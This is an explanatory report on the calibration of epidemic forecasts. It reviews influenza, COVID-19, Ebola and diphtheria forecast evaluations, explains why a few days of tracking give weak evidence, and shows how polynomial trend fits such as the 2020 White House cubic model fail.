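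*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers a similar target, influenza hospital admissions in US states and territories. In the ensemble's best weeks, its 95% bands held in every state. In the worst week of 2021–22, 75% of the one-week-ahead bands held, and in the worst week of 2022–23, in November, 29% did. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the lowest weekly figures were 62% in 2021–22 and 15% in 2022–23. The forecasts performed worse when admissions were changing quickly, as the COVID-19 case forecasts did when cases were.

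Many individual models are still overconfident. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, a forecasting group's review of its own and other teams' work, reports that most influenza models had poor 95% coverage, probably because their outer quantiles were too close together. Only about a quarter of the models had 50% bands that held between 40% and 60% of the time. Giving more weight to models with good recent scores can help an ensemble. For the 2023–24 influenza season, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* compares ensembles weighted this way with one that treated all models equally. For states and territories, the 95% bands of every weighted ensemble had coverage closer to 95% than those of the equally weighted one. However, the weighted ensemble for US COVID-19 cases had not beaten the simple median.

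ECDC runs RespiCast, a European hub that combines different teams' forecasts of respiratory illness one to four weeks ahead. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) evaluates forecasts of the rates of influenza-like illness and acute respiratory infection seen in primary care in 26 countries over the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. It uses the weighted interval score, which is useful for comparing models but cannot be converted into coverage, so the paper does not show how often 95% bands held.

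### Why the recent record looks better

England's forecasts differed from the US case forecasts of 2020 and 2021 in several ways, so their better record cannot be attributed to any one difference. One is that the forecasters knew the diseases better. Influenza returns every winter, and one of the English models used growth rates from earlier seasons. But the US influenza forecasts had the same advantage, and 71% of their one-week bands did not contain the reported value in the worst week of 2022–23.

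Ensembles cannot be the whole explanation either. The US case forecasts also used an ensemble, and its coverage fell below 50% in November 2020. Combining models widens the bands and evens out errors that differ between models, but it cannot correct an error that all the models share.

The choice of target probably matters more. Case counts depend heavily on who gets tested, as the German figures showed. Forecasters also have few earlier signals from which to predict cases. Deaths and hospital admissions follow cases, so forecasters can use the latest case counts to predict them. Lopez and colleagues note that forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States had better scores and coverage than the case forecasts. They also mention good forecasts of hospital admissions in France, which likewise used local case counts.

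The English forecasts also looked only two weeks ahead, while the US evaluation included forecasts for three and four weeks, and its coverage was worse at four weeks than at one. Longer-range forecasts can still have high coverage if their bands are wide enough. New Zealand's 95% bands, evaluated in *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, held more than 95% of the time over 28 days because they were too wide.

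The most important difference seems to be how fast the epidemics were changing. England's bands held while admissions were steady and failed more often when influenza rose sharply. The recent record therefore does not show that forecasters have become much better at predicting a growing epidemic. A new outbreak that people have started to forecast because it is growing is more like the United States in November 2020 than an English winter with steady admissions.

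### Forecasts for new diseases

Murph and colleagues developed a forecasting method for new diseases, which have no earlier seasons to learn from. It compares the latest five weeks of data with segments of simulated outbreaks and continues the trend of the closest matches. They tested it on 23,068 forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases in US states, one to four weeks ahead. Overall coverage was close to nominal at every level from 10% to 99%, though slightly too high for bands up to 70% and slightly too low from 80% upwards.

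This result is probably due largely to how the method sets the width of its bands. It estimates the spread of a negative binomial distribution from its own recent forecast errors, separately for each horizon, so the bands widen after large errors. But it needs about 11 weeks of data to make this estimate, and until then the forecaster has to choose the spread or tune it on simulated outbreaks. The coverage test started in August 2020, months into the pandemic, so it does not show how the bands would perform in the first weeks of an outbreak.

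The researchers also acknowledge that, although they kept real data out of the method's tuning, they knew throughout its development how well it performed on real data, and that they had far more time than teams working during the pandemic. Forecasts made under those conditions are likely to look better than forecasts made in real time.

In a later test, also on past data, Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, trained neural networks on simulated outbreaks and on data from other respiratory diseases. They then forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in US states from June 2020 to December 2022. Coverage was close to the nominal level one week ahead but had fallen below it by four weeks ahead.

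The 2014–15 Ebola epidemic in West Africa is closer to the 2026 outbreak in the DRC, and some forecasts were made public while it was happening. In *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (2019), Funk, Camacho and colleagues evaluated their own weekly forecasts for Western Area, a region of Sierra Leone. Their model allowed the transmission rate to drift over time. They compared 16 ways of projecting the fitted model forward, including the one they had used for the public forecasts. There were 24 forecasts one week ahead and 21 four weeks ahead.

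Funk and colleagues tested whether the counts were spread evenly over the forecast distributions, rather than counting how many fell inside the bands. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a spread at least this uneven if the forecasts were calibrated. They took 0.1 or more to mean no evidence of poor calibration, and 0.01 or less to mean good evidence of it. They also measured bias, which is zero if counts fall evenly above and below the middle of the forecast and 100% if every forecast lies entirely above the count.

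| Weeks ahead | p-value, best version | p-value, published version | Bias, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.03 | below 0.01 | 30% |
| 4 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 40% |

The best version was well calibrated at most two weeks ahead, but the version the public saw was poorly calibrated at every horizon. Funk and colleagues found that the ranking of the versions changed little from very early in the outbreak, so they could have spotted the problem and switched versions if they had scored their forecasts at the time.

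A bias of 40% means that the count fell, on average, at about the 30th percentile of the forecast distribution instead of the 50th, not that the forecasts were 40% too high. Funk and colleagues say the model overestimated because it assumed no trend in transmission, although transmission was falling, and gave some probability to very high transmission rates.

Forecasts can be poorly calibrated without being overconfident. These Ebola forecasts were probably too wide as well as too high. One week ahead, the typical spread of the best version was equivalent to a standard deviation of 91 cases. For a normal distribution, that implies an average error of about 73 cases, but the actual average was 42. Three weeks ahead, the spread was 230 cases and the average error was 93.

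Other forecasts for the same epidemic had bands that were too narrow. *Using digital surveillance tools for near real-time mapping* describes a model that estimated the reproduction number from two weeks of data and projected cases in the three worst-affected countries four weeks ahead. Its 95% bands contained 53.7% of weekly counts when the model used WHO data, and 48.7% and 49.8% when it used data from ProMED and HealthMap, two online outbreak-reporting services. Counts therefore fell outside the bands 9.3 to 10.3 times as often as the expected 5%. The data source made little difference compared with the shortfall from 95%.

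Modellers' choice of data also affected how narrow their intervals were. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, compares 16 published country-level intervals for the basic reproduction number. The median interval was about 85% narrower for models fitted to cumulative counts than for those fitted to weekly or other separate counts. These were confidence intervals for a parameter, not prediction bands, but a forecaster who is too certain of the reproduction number will also be too certain of next month's cases.

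### What happens at turning points

Bands have held best at horizons of one or two weeks, during steady phases and when forecasters combined several models. They have failed most often when an epidemic changed direction or speed. Counts rise above the band at the start of a wave and fall below it when forecasters do not recognise a peak.

A forecast band can miss when an outbreak has just peaked, as happened with diphtheria in late 2017 in camps in Bangladesh for people displaced from Myanmar. *Real-time analysis of the diphtheria outbreak in forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals* examines forecasts that modellers prepared for the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières. Using the data available on 12 December, the final version of their model put the peak in the Balukhali camp on 19 December, with 303 cases that day and a 95% band of 122 to 599. The outbreak had already peaked on 10 December,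 two days before the forecast, but this was not yet visible in the incomplete data. Balukhali had 54 cases on 19 December, less than half the band's lower limit.

Forecasts of an animal outbreak showed the same pattern. In *A real-time forecasting framework for emerging infectious diseases affecting animal populations*, Theng, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied their model to the 2007 equine influenza outbreak in Australia, using the data available three, five and seven weeks after its detection. Early forecasts were very uncertain or too high, but became more accurate once the peak had formed. By then, it is easier for anyone to estimate how large the outbreak will become, which is the question that matters most to people planning a response.

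Forecasters can sometimes predict a turn in cases if they have information beyond total case counts. Osthus and colleagues gave some of their models separate case counts for each coronavirus variant. At the Omicron peak in New Mexico in early 2022, those models correctly forecast a steep drop, while models given only total cases forecast a flat line or a slight decline. But a new outbreak may have only one variant in its first weeks, and then variant counts would not help.

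A reasonable first guess is that a 95% band will hold about 50% of the time four weeks ahead in a growing outbreak of a new disease. The US case forecasts fell below that in growth phases, and the less successful Ebola forecasts were close to it. One week ahead, bands have held anywhere from less than 50% to nearly 95% of the time, so a single guess is harder to defend. A five-day band should hold more often than a one-week band, because most of the people whose cases will appear in the reports are already infected. But the evaluations for new diseases start at one week, so there is little direct evidence on such short forecasts.

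## What a few days of tracking can show

Suppose all five 80% bands in the example record hold. If the five days were independent tests, the probability of this would be the bands' true coverage raised to the fifth power, which is 0.77 for 95% coverage, 0.33 for 80%, and 0.03 for 50%. Five hits are therefore strong evidence against 50% coverage, but they favour 95% coverage over 80% by only 2.4 to 1.

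If the true coverage were 55%, five straight hits would have a probability of about 5% (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). A forecaster with five hits can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that the bands contain the later count more than about 55% of the time, and a stronger claim would need a much longer run.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Straight hits needed | Tests needed if one band misses |
|---|---|---|
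| Coverage above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Coverage above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Coverage above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Coverage above 95% | 59 | 93 |

If a forecaster's 95% bands contain the later count exactly 95% of the time, the chance of 59 hits in a row is only about 5%. A run of hits can show that the bands are wide enough, but not whether they are wider than necessary.

### Why five days are not five tests

This arithmetic overstates the evidence, because the errors on neighbouring days have common causes. A forecaster who expects growth of 0.05 a day when the true rate is 0.08 will predict too few cases on all five days. If a laboratory runs out of test kits on Monday, the counts may be too low until Thursday. If the forecast is for the cumulative count, each day's total also includes all the earlier cases.

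Running totals are correlated from day to day even when the daily counts are independent. If daily errors are independent and equally variable, the errors in the totals for days 4 and 5 have a correlation of √(4/5), or 0.89. All five of a perfect forecaster's cumulative counts will fall on the same side of the central forecast 49% of the time, compared with 6% for five independent counts. Someone who sees five totals in a row slightly above the forecast may therefore suspect a bias where there is none.

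Hits also come together. Under the same assumptions, five 80% bands for running totals all hold 54% of the time, not 33%.

A simple formula shows how much information dependent tests contain. If every pair of n tests has the same correlation ρ between hits, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent tests. Five days with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 tests, and with a correlation of 0.9 they are worth 1.1. In the limit, where one cause decides whether all five bands hold, five days are a single observation.

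The table compares 95% bands that contain the later count 95% of the time with 95% bands that contain it half the time, which is about the rate forecasters should expect four weeks ahead in a growing outbreak.

| Result | Probability if coverage is 95% | Probability if coverage is 50% | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hits, independent days | 0.77 | 0.03 | 25 to 1 for 95% |
| Five hits, running totals | 0.86 | 0.13 | 7 to 1 for 95% |
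| Five hits, fully dependent days | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 to 1 for 95% |
| Five misses, fully dependent days | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 to 1 for 50% |

In the fully dependent case, a reader who initially considered 95% and 50% coverage equally likely should put the chance of 95% coverage at 66% after the hits and 9% after the misses. Hits are weaker evidence than misses because bands with 50% coverage still hold half the time, while bands with 95% coverage rarely miss. The difference is smaller for 80% bands, because one in five is expected to miss. A hit favours 80% coverage over 50% by 1.6 to 1, and a miss favours 50% by 2.5 to 1. A miss is also much weaker evidence if the ministry merged two databases that day.

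Correlated errors also weaken formal tests of coverage. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applies such tests to simulated forecasts, each covering 24 steps ahead. One test almost always detected a fault built into the forecast bands when errors at different steps were weakly correlated, but only 48% of the time when the correlation was 0.9.

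With a long record, an analyst can estimate the dependence between successive results. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) examines whether 90% bands for electricity demand that hold only 85% of the time are faulty or whether the shortfall is due to chance. Over 100 independent hours, the standard error of 90% coverage is 3 percentage points, so 85% would be 1.7 standard errors too low. If the 100 hours are equivalent to only 25 independent ones, the standard error is 6 points and the shortfall is unremarkable. To set the standard error, Zhai and colleagues divide the earlier record into blocks, calculate the share of hits in each, and measure how much that share varies between blocks. Five days of an outbreak do not provide enough blocks for this, so the forecaster has to judge the dependence from what is known about the reporting system.

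### Eighteen experts and one outcome

Adding forecasters does not solve the problem if they all forecast the same outcome. On 16 and 17 March 2020, researchers asked 18 experts in infectious disease modelling how many COVID-19 cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. Commentators soon spread the result that the outcome fell within only three of the 18 experts' 80% ranges.

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) explain in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* that each of the 18 experts gave a smallest, a most likely and a largest number. The 80% range, from 10,500 to 81,500, was for the group's combined forecast, not for individual experts. The count reached 139,061, above the largest number that 15 of the 18 had given.

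Even if the 18 ranges had been 80% ranges, good calibration would not have required about 14 of them to hold. Suppose 18 forecasters in the example outbreak have the same data, use the same correct method and publish the same 80% band for day 5. Their bands will all hold or all miss, and in one outbreak out of five they will all miss, even though every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Testing calibration therefore requires forecasts on many questions rather than many people's forecasts on one question.

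The experts surveyed in March 2020 shared a cause of error, the rapid growth in testing. According to the political blog Hot Air (2020), the United States was running 10,000 to 15,000 tests a day at the time of the survey and 100,000 a day by 29 March. An expert who expected testing to grow slowly would have forecast too few reported cases, even with a good understanding of the virus. A week after the survey, the group's estimate for the same date was 117,000, much closer to the outcome.

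The 15 high estimates that fell short are closer to one bad miss than to 15 separate ones. It was still a serious miss, because the case count was 1.7 times the upper limit of the combined band. A count just above the limit would have been much weaker evidence of overconfidence.

The organisers repeated the survey every week, which gives a better test. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) report 13 forecasts, made between February and May 2020, of the number of cases at the end of the same week. The group's 90% band contained the actual number all 13 times. If the weeks were independent, this would let us say with 95% confidence that such bands contain the actual number more than 79% of the time.

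Despite the unbroken run, the group's median forecast in the first four surveys was on average 51% below the reported count. The bands held because they were so wide. In the fifth survey, the 80% band for 22 March ran from 7,061 to 24,180 cases. There were 33,404, so that band missed, but the week is still among the 13 in which the 90% band held.

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues ran a larger survey, which asked 140 UK experts for 75% ranges on four questions about the pandemic at the end of the year. The share of experts whose ranges contained the outcome was 36%, 40%, 42% and 57% on the four questions. The experts gave 402 usable ranges, but there were only four outcomes to check them against. Those outcomes were not independent, because the researchers estimated UK infections by dividing UK deaths by the fatality rate, and both of those were also among the four answers. The survey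 is therefore better evidence of how the experts compared with the public than of how overconfident experts are in general. The 2,086 members of the public who answered the same questions gave ranges that contained the outcome only 8–20% of the time. An analysis that Recchia and colleagues cite is more convincing evidence about experts' overconfidence in general. It collected about 5,000 ranges at the 90% level from 27 studies in which professionals judged matters in their own fields, and in every study fewer than 90% of the ranges contained the true answer.

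Computer models also share errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the 28 models that contributed to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub between April 2020 and November 2021. If their errors had been independent and unbiased, averaging the models should have produced a 97% improvement, but the actual improvement was 34%. Part of the gap probably reflects bias in individual models, and the rest comes from shared errors.

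### Three futures for the example outbreak

A hit may also say little about what happens next. From day 0, the example outbreak could grow exponentially or keep adding 50 cases a day. It could also be at the inflection point of a logistic curve, the standard S-shaped curve, and flatten towards a ceiling of 2,000. The logistic curve is then

C(t) = 2,000 / (1 + e^(−0.1t)),

which also gives 1,000 cases and 50 new cases a day at t = 0.

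| Future | Day 5 | Day 14 | Day 30 | Chance that the day 5 count falls in the posted band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 2,000 | 1,245 | 1,604 | 1,905 | 70% |
| Steady, 50 a day | 1,250 | 1,700 | 2,500 | 73% |
| Exponential | 1,284 | 2,014 | 4,482 | 83% |

By day 30 the exponential outbreak is more than twice as large as the logistic one, but on day 5 they differ by only 39 cases. With k = 10, the random variation in five days of counts has a standard deviation of about 39 cases. The logistic and steady curves differ by 5 cases on day 5, far too few to detect.

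The last column shows how little the forecaster learns from a hit. The posted day 5 band of 1,225 to 1,345 assumes exponential growth, but all three curves pass through it. If a reader starts out thinking the three futures are equally likely, a hit on day 5 should raise their probability of exponential growth only from 33% to 37%. That hardly helps a ministry decide whether it will need beds for 900 or 3,500 more patients by day 30.

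Telling the growth curves apart takes more than five days of data. The gap between exponential and steady growth exceeds two standard deviations of the noise on day 9, and the gap between steady growth and the logistic curve exceeds it on day 17. These dates assume that the forecaster knows the starting rate of 50 a day exactly, and they would be later if the rate were estimated.

*Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* examines the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which had two waves. Its method could detect the three turning points only 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that projections of the final size of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil stabilized once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

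The same problem arises with models that all predict exponential growth at first. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) uses the SIR model, which divides people into susceptible, infectious and recovered, as an example. In this model, the basic reproduction number is 1 plus the growth rate times the average infectious period. An outbreak with a growth rate of 1/28 per day could therefore have a reproduction number of 1.5 and an infectious period of 14 days, 2.0 and 28 days, or 2.5 and 42 days. All three versions fit the early counts equally well, but if nothing changed, they predict that 58%, 80% and 89% of the population, respectively, would eventually be infected.

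*Characterizing the Initial Phase of Epidemic Growth on some Empirical Networks* (2017) points out that slow exponential growth is hard to distinguish from polynomial growth, in which cases rise as a power of time. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* concludes that early data may not be enough to establish the type of growth or the final size of an epidemic, even when nobody intervenes. A forecaster who assumes exponential growth can then greatly overestimate the epidemic.

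In *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown*, Jiang, Yin and colleagues (2022) modelled the outbreak using an equation with three parameters: the rate of spread, the share of infected people in quarantine, and the time from infection to a positive test. In a forecast finished on 10 April, they predicted that daily cases would start to fall around 13 April and that the total would exceed 300,000. They then compared the forecast with the counts up to 16 April. Daily cases peaked on 13 April and the total passed 300,000 on the 14th, which the researchers described as "perfectly matching" the prediction. Those six days of data could not show whether the forecast would hold over a longer period.

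Forecasting the date of a peak is a harder test than forecasting a total, so the success is some evidence for the method. But it was only one peak, and the forecast had no uncertainty range. When Jiang and colleagues went on to forecast the end of the outbreak, they fitted the equation twice. The fit to data from 11 to 21 April predicted that daily cases would drop below 1,000 by 11 May. The fit to data from 11 to 20 April predicted that daily cases would stay above 1,000 until early June. Jiang and colleagues considered the earlier date too optimistic and chose the second fit to represent looser quarantine and less frequent testing. A single day of data changed the forecast by about three weeks, and the successful check in mid-April could not show which fit to believe.

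### A forecast for California, checked after four days

The blog post *Coronavirus*, published on 29 March 2020, is an unusually open example of short-term tracking because its author added updates without changing the original forecasts. It forecast 10,000 to 40,000 cases among the people who received California's first 89,000 tests. The author estimated about 16,500 cases by assuming that pending tests would be positive as often as completed ones, then put a wide range around that figure. The author expected the count to reach the range by about 3 April if laboratories kept pace, and expected new cases to jump from about 800 a day to "a few thousand" around 29 or 30 March.

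On 1 April the author compared the forecast with four more days of data. The share of positive results had kept rising, so the author raised the lower limit from 10,000 to 15,000 cases. Because laboratories had not kept pace, the author also moved the expected date from 3 April to about 17 April and did not expect 15,000 cases before 10 April.

The California Department of Public Health published the official counts in a daily news release, *State Officials Announce Latest COVID-19 Facts* (2020). The table shows the number of cases divided by the number of test results for six of these releases.

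| Release | Confirmed cases | Test results received | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 5,763 | 27,251 | 21% |
| 31 March | 6,932 | 28,704 | 24% |
| 3 April | 10,701 | 35,267 | 30% |
| 4 April | 12,026 | 113,687 | 11% |
| 7 April | 15,865 | 143,172 | 11% |
| 17 April | 27,528 | 251,614 | 11% |

Daily cases did not jump when forecast. The count in the department's 30 March release implies about 560 new cases a day over the previous two days, and the 31 March release added 1,169. The daily increase was still only 1,325 on 4 April.

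The total of 12,026 on 4 April falls inside the original range and below the revised one, so after four days of tracking the author had replaced a forecast that would have been right with one that was wrong. The revision relied on the rising share of positive results, which looked like four days of consistent evidence. Between the releases of 3 and 4 April, the number of results more than tripled while cases rose by only 12%, so nearly all the added results must have been negative. Laboratories had probably been reporting positive results sooner than negative ones. If so, this affected all four days, and the rising share of positives reflected reporting delays rather than the epidemic.

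Even the original range may have been wrong. It covered cases among people tested by 27 March, but the official count also includes cases among people tested later. In the 4 April release, 10.6% of the results were positive. If the same share of the first 89,000 tests was positive, that would be about 9,400 cases, just below the range's lower limit. The official figures don't separate the two groups, so they can't be used to check this.

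The revised forecast had the same weakness. The count had passed 15,000 by the 7 April release, three days before the earliest date the author had allowed. The 17 April count of 27,528 was near the middle of the forecast range of 15,000 to 40,000, but that release covered more than 250,000 results, nearly three times as many tests as the forecast was about. Someone who checked only that date would have credited the author with a success that came mostly from people tested in April.

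### Getting more from a short test

Forecasters can improve a short test by adding observations whose errors have different causes from those in the first five totals, but not by checking the same totals more carefully.

One way to learn more from a few days of tracking is to forecast several places. If the example country has ten provinces with separate laboratories and separate outbreaks, ten bands for day 5 provide more information than one national band. The gain is smaller if the provinces' results are correlated: with a correlation of 0.3 between hits, ten provinces provide about as much information as 2.7 independent tests, and adding more provinces can't raise that above about 3.3. Provinces that send their samples to one national laboratory may provide little more information than a single test. The forecaster should also list which provinces count before the data arrive, because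 ten 80% bands will usually include one or two misses, and leaving those out afterward would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

Repeating the forecast from later dates helps more, because each new forecast has new infections to predict. A forecaster who posts a seven-day forecast every Monday has five results after five weeks, and no two of them cover the same day. Posting one every day instead would give 35 results, but forecasts made on neighbouring days share six of their seven days. Weekly forecasts are still not fully independent, because forecasters tend to be too low in every week of a growing wave, but their bands can miss for different reasons. If the bands hold half the time and the weeks are close to independent, the forecaster has about a 97% chance of seeing at least one miss in five weeks.

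Weekly totals are better targets than daily counts. If a laboratory reports Tuesday's results on Wednesday, the delay creates errors in two daily forecasts but doesn't change the weekly total. Using weekly totals also prevents a forecaster from counting one accurate week as seven successes.

A short tracking test works only if the forecaster states the stopping date in advance. Suppose the bands contain the actual count only half the time, and the days are independent. The chance of five straight hits, meaning days when the count falls within the band, is 3% over five days chosen beforehand. The chance rises to 35% if the forecaster tracks for four weeks and may announce success after any five hits in a row. Dependence between days makes long runs of hits even more common. A reader who sees a chart with five good days should therefore find out when the tracking started and whether the forecaster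 had said in advance when it would end.

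## Why trend curves fail near an inflection point

On day 0, the example outbreak could be growing exponentially, adding a steady 50 cases a day, or about to level off, and the next five counts would look much the same in each scenario. Many people who chart an outbreak choose among these by fitting a curve to the counts so far and extending it. Spreadsheets make this easy, usually with a polynomial or an S-shaped curve. The resulting forecast can be accurate for several days and absurd a month later. It is least reliable around the inflection point, when readers most want to know what comes next.

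### What a polynomial fit does

A polynomial adds up powers of time, each multiplied by a constant:

C(t) = w₀ + w₁t + w₂t² + … + w_d t^d.

The highest power, d, is the degree. A polynomial of degree 1 is a straight line, degree 2 a quadratic and degree 3 a cubic. The usual fitting method, least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the curve and the counts by adjusting the constants. With enough powers the fit is always perfect. A polynomial of degree 14 can pass exactly through any fifteen counts, even random ones.

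People often judge a fit by R², the share of the variance in the data that the curve accounts for, but almost any smooth rising curve gets a high R² on cumulative counts. If the example outbreak has grown at exactly 0.05 a day, without noise, a quadratic fitted to the fifteen cumulative counts from day −14 to day 0 has an R² of 0.99997, even though it is the wrong curve for exponential growth. It gives 1,261 cases for day 5, when the true count is 1,284, and 3,045 for day 28, when the true count is 4,055.

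The constants in an epidemic model represent quantities such as how many people each case infects, so a modeller who learns that schools have closed can change the relevant one. A polynomial has no constant that represents transmission, isolation or the number of people left to infect. According to GraphPad's *Usefulness of polynomial models*, a guide to the statistics program Prism, polynomial equations rarely describe a biological process but often work well for estimating unknown values between known ones. Between two counts, the data on both sides constrain the curve. After the last count, there are no data to constrain it, and the term with the highest power soon outweighs the others. The sign of that term's constant then determines whether the curve heads for plus or minus infinity.

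### A cubic for the example outbreak

Suppose the example outbreak follows the logistic curve with a ceiling of 2,000, whose inflection point is day 0. The cubic that matches the curve most closely around that day is

C(t) ≈ 1,000 + 50t − t³/24.

The formula has no t² term because the cumulative curve stops steepening at the inflection point, so its curvature there is zero.

| Day | Logistic curve | Cubic |
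|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,245 | 1,245 |
| 10 | 1,462 | 1,458 |
| 20 | 1,762 | 1,667 |
| 30 | 1,905 | 1,375 |
| 35 | 1,941 | 964 |
| 40 | 1,964 | 333 |

The cubic is nearly perfect for ten days, but it peaks on day 20, falls back to 1,000 by about day 35 and drops below zero on day 43. A cumulative count can fall only if the ministry withdraws cases. The cubic also fails for earlier dates, giving 1,667 cases on day −40, when the outbreak had 36.

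A higher-degree polynomial is more accurate only for a limited time. Adding the next term, t⁵/24,000, gives 1,800 cases on day 20, which is closer to the true value than the cubic's 1,667, but it gives 4,600 on day 40. For this curve, adding more terms improves the approximation only up to about day 31. After that, the errors grow without limit as the degree rises. This polynomial is also derived from the true curve, which no forecaster has.

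### Which way a quadratic bends

A quadratic has a constant bend. If the bend is positive, the forecast accelerates forever, and if it is negative, the forecast peaks and then falls. The table shows 40-day forecasts from quadratics matched to the exact level, slope and bend of the logistic curve on three different days.

| Day of the last data | Quadratic, 40 days later | Logistic curve, 40 days later |
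|---|---|---|
| −10 | 3,565 | 1,905 |
| 0 | 3,000 | 1,964 |
| 10 | 1,581 | 1,987 |

The first forecast is far too high, and the last, which has already peaked and begun to fall, is too low. The only change in the outbreak during those 20 days was that it passed its inflection point.

When case counts straddle the inflection point, random noise can determine whether a fitted quadratic bends up or down. Fitting a quadratic to the cumulative count amounts to drawing a straight line through new cases. Consider a line fitted to the fifteen daily counts from day −7 to day 7. New cases rise until day 0 and then fall by the same amount, so without noise the line would be flat. With negative binomial noise (k = 10), its slope has a standard error of about one case a day per day, and the forecast is about as likely to show the outbreak speeding up as fading. If the slope is plus one, the quadratic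 reaches about 3,360 cumulative cases on day 35, and if it is minus one, about 2,140. The logistic curve reaches 1,941.

### China's counts in February 2020

On 5 February 2020 a Reddit user fitted quadratics to the COVID-19 cases and deaths that WHO had reported for China up to the day before. The fit had an R² of 0.9995, and some readers took this as a sign that the government was inventing its figures. Hunt (2020), in *Body Count*, argued that an uncontrolled epidemic must grow exponentially, so real data should not fit a quadratic so well. Hunt also cited the next six reports as evidence, calling them "eerily close" to the projection. They ran from 24,363 cases on 5 February to 40,171 on 10 February.

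Subtracting each of those totals from the next gives 3,697 new cases, then 3,151, 3,387, 2,653 and 2,920. On a quadratic that bends upwards, new cases rise by the same amount every day, but these were already falling. Hunt noticed that the cases were levelling off, but attributed this to political adjustment. Deaths stayed closer to the quadratic, but they stayed just as close to a rule that Hunt made up to show how easily officials could invent such a series. Under that rule, cumulative deaths rise by 15% one day, 14% the next, then 13%, and so on. By 10 February it gave 901 deaths, and China had reported 908. When two unrelated formulas match the same few days, the match is poor evidence for either formula or for fraud.

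*Quadratic models and (un)falsified data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the calculation with new cases per day. R² falls to 0.96, and a power law with the same number of constants fits slightly better. The quadratic pattern broke down shortly after people noticed it. It also gives a negative number of new cases for dates before about 20 January.

An epidemic can plausibly grow roughly quadratically for a time. Maier and Brockmann (2020), in *Effective containment explains subexponential growth in recent confirmed COVID-19 cases in China*, found that cases in Hubei, the province where the outbreak began, rose in proportion to t^2.3 from 24 January to 9 February. For the other provinces combined, the exponent was 1.9. Maier and Brockmann attribute this growth to lockdowns and changes in behaviour, which shielded people from exposure about as fast as infections ran their course.

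*Piecewise quadratic growth during the 2019 novel coronavirus epidemic* (Brandenburg, 2020) gives a geometrical explanation for quadratic growth. If an infected area can spread only at its edge, new cases depend on the length of the edge, which grows with the square root of the number already infected. This is Chowell and colleagues' growth formula with p = 0.5, and it makes the total grow with the square of time. A quadratic can therefore describe real transmission. But the same curve fits both explanations, and under either one, a forecaster can't tell from the curve alone when the pattern will stop.

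In China outside Hubei, quadratic growth in cases stopped around 2 February, at about 6,000 cases. If the total had kept growing with the square of the time since 20 January, it would have reached about 160,000 by 28 March, but the actual figure was 13,600. For deaths worldwide, the same kind of curve was too low. Brandenburg's first quadratic, (t/0.7)² with t in days since 20 January, stayed within a few percent of reported deaths for about 30 days. Extended to 19 April, it gives about 16,500 deaths. By then the epidemic had gone through a phase of exponential growth and into a much steeper quadratic, which gives about 171,000.

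Maier and Brockmann did much better with a model that represents transmission, isolation and lockdowns. They fitted it to counts from before 12 February, when a change of definition added about 15,000 cases in Hubei in one day. The model's final total was 4% too low for Hubei, excluding those added cases, and 7% too low for the rest of China. Modelling the mechanism probably helped, but so did the date of the fit. Growth outside Hubei had been slowing for more than a week by then, so the slowdown was already in the data.

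### The White House "cubic model"

On 5 May 2020 the White House Council of Economic Advisers posted a chart of reported daily COVID-19 deaths in the United States. It also showed several forecasts by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington and a curve labelled as a cubic fit. The economist Kevin Hassett, an adviser to President Trump, had prepared the curve, which peaked in April and fell to almost zero in mid-May.

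StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020), by the statistician Thomas Lumley, gives a formula that reproduces the curve. With t as the day of the year and natural logarithms, it is

log(deaths + 0.5) = −0.0000393t³ + 0.00804t² − 0.329t − 0.865.

For 15 May, which was day 136, the right-hand side is about 4.24, which means about 70 deaths. Because the coefficient of t³ is negative, the logarithm falls faster and faster, and from late May the formula gives fewer than zero deaths a day. For 1 December 2019, it gives about 33 million deaths. Lumley argues that the fitting process does not take account of the direction of time, so there is little more reason to trust the curve in June than in December.

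The formula gives about 820 deaths for 5 May, the day of the post, but more than 2,000 people died that day, according to Business Insider's *White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett created a baffling 'cubic model'* (2020). The formula implies roughly 3,900 deaths from 5 to 15 May, but the reported total rose from a little over 70,000 in the first week of May to nearly 87,000 on 15 May. Mediaite's *Ten Days Ago, White House Economic Team Projected Pandemic Deaths Would Fall* (2020) reported more than 1,000 deaths on 15 May alone.

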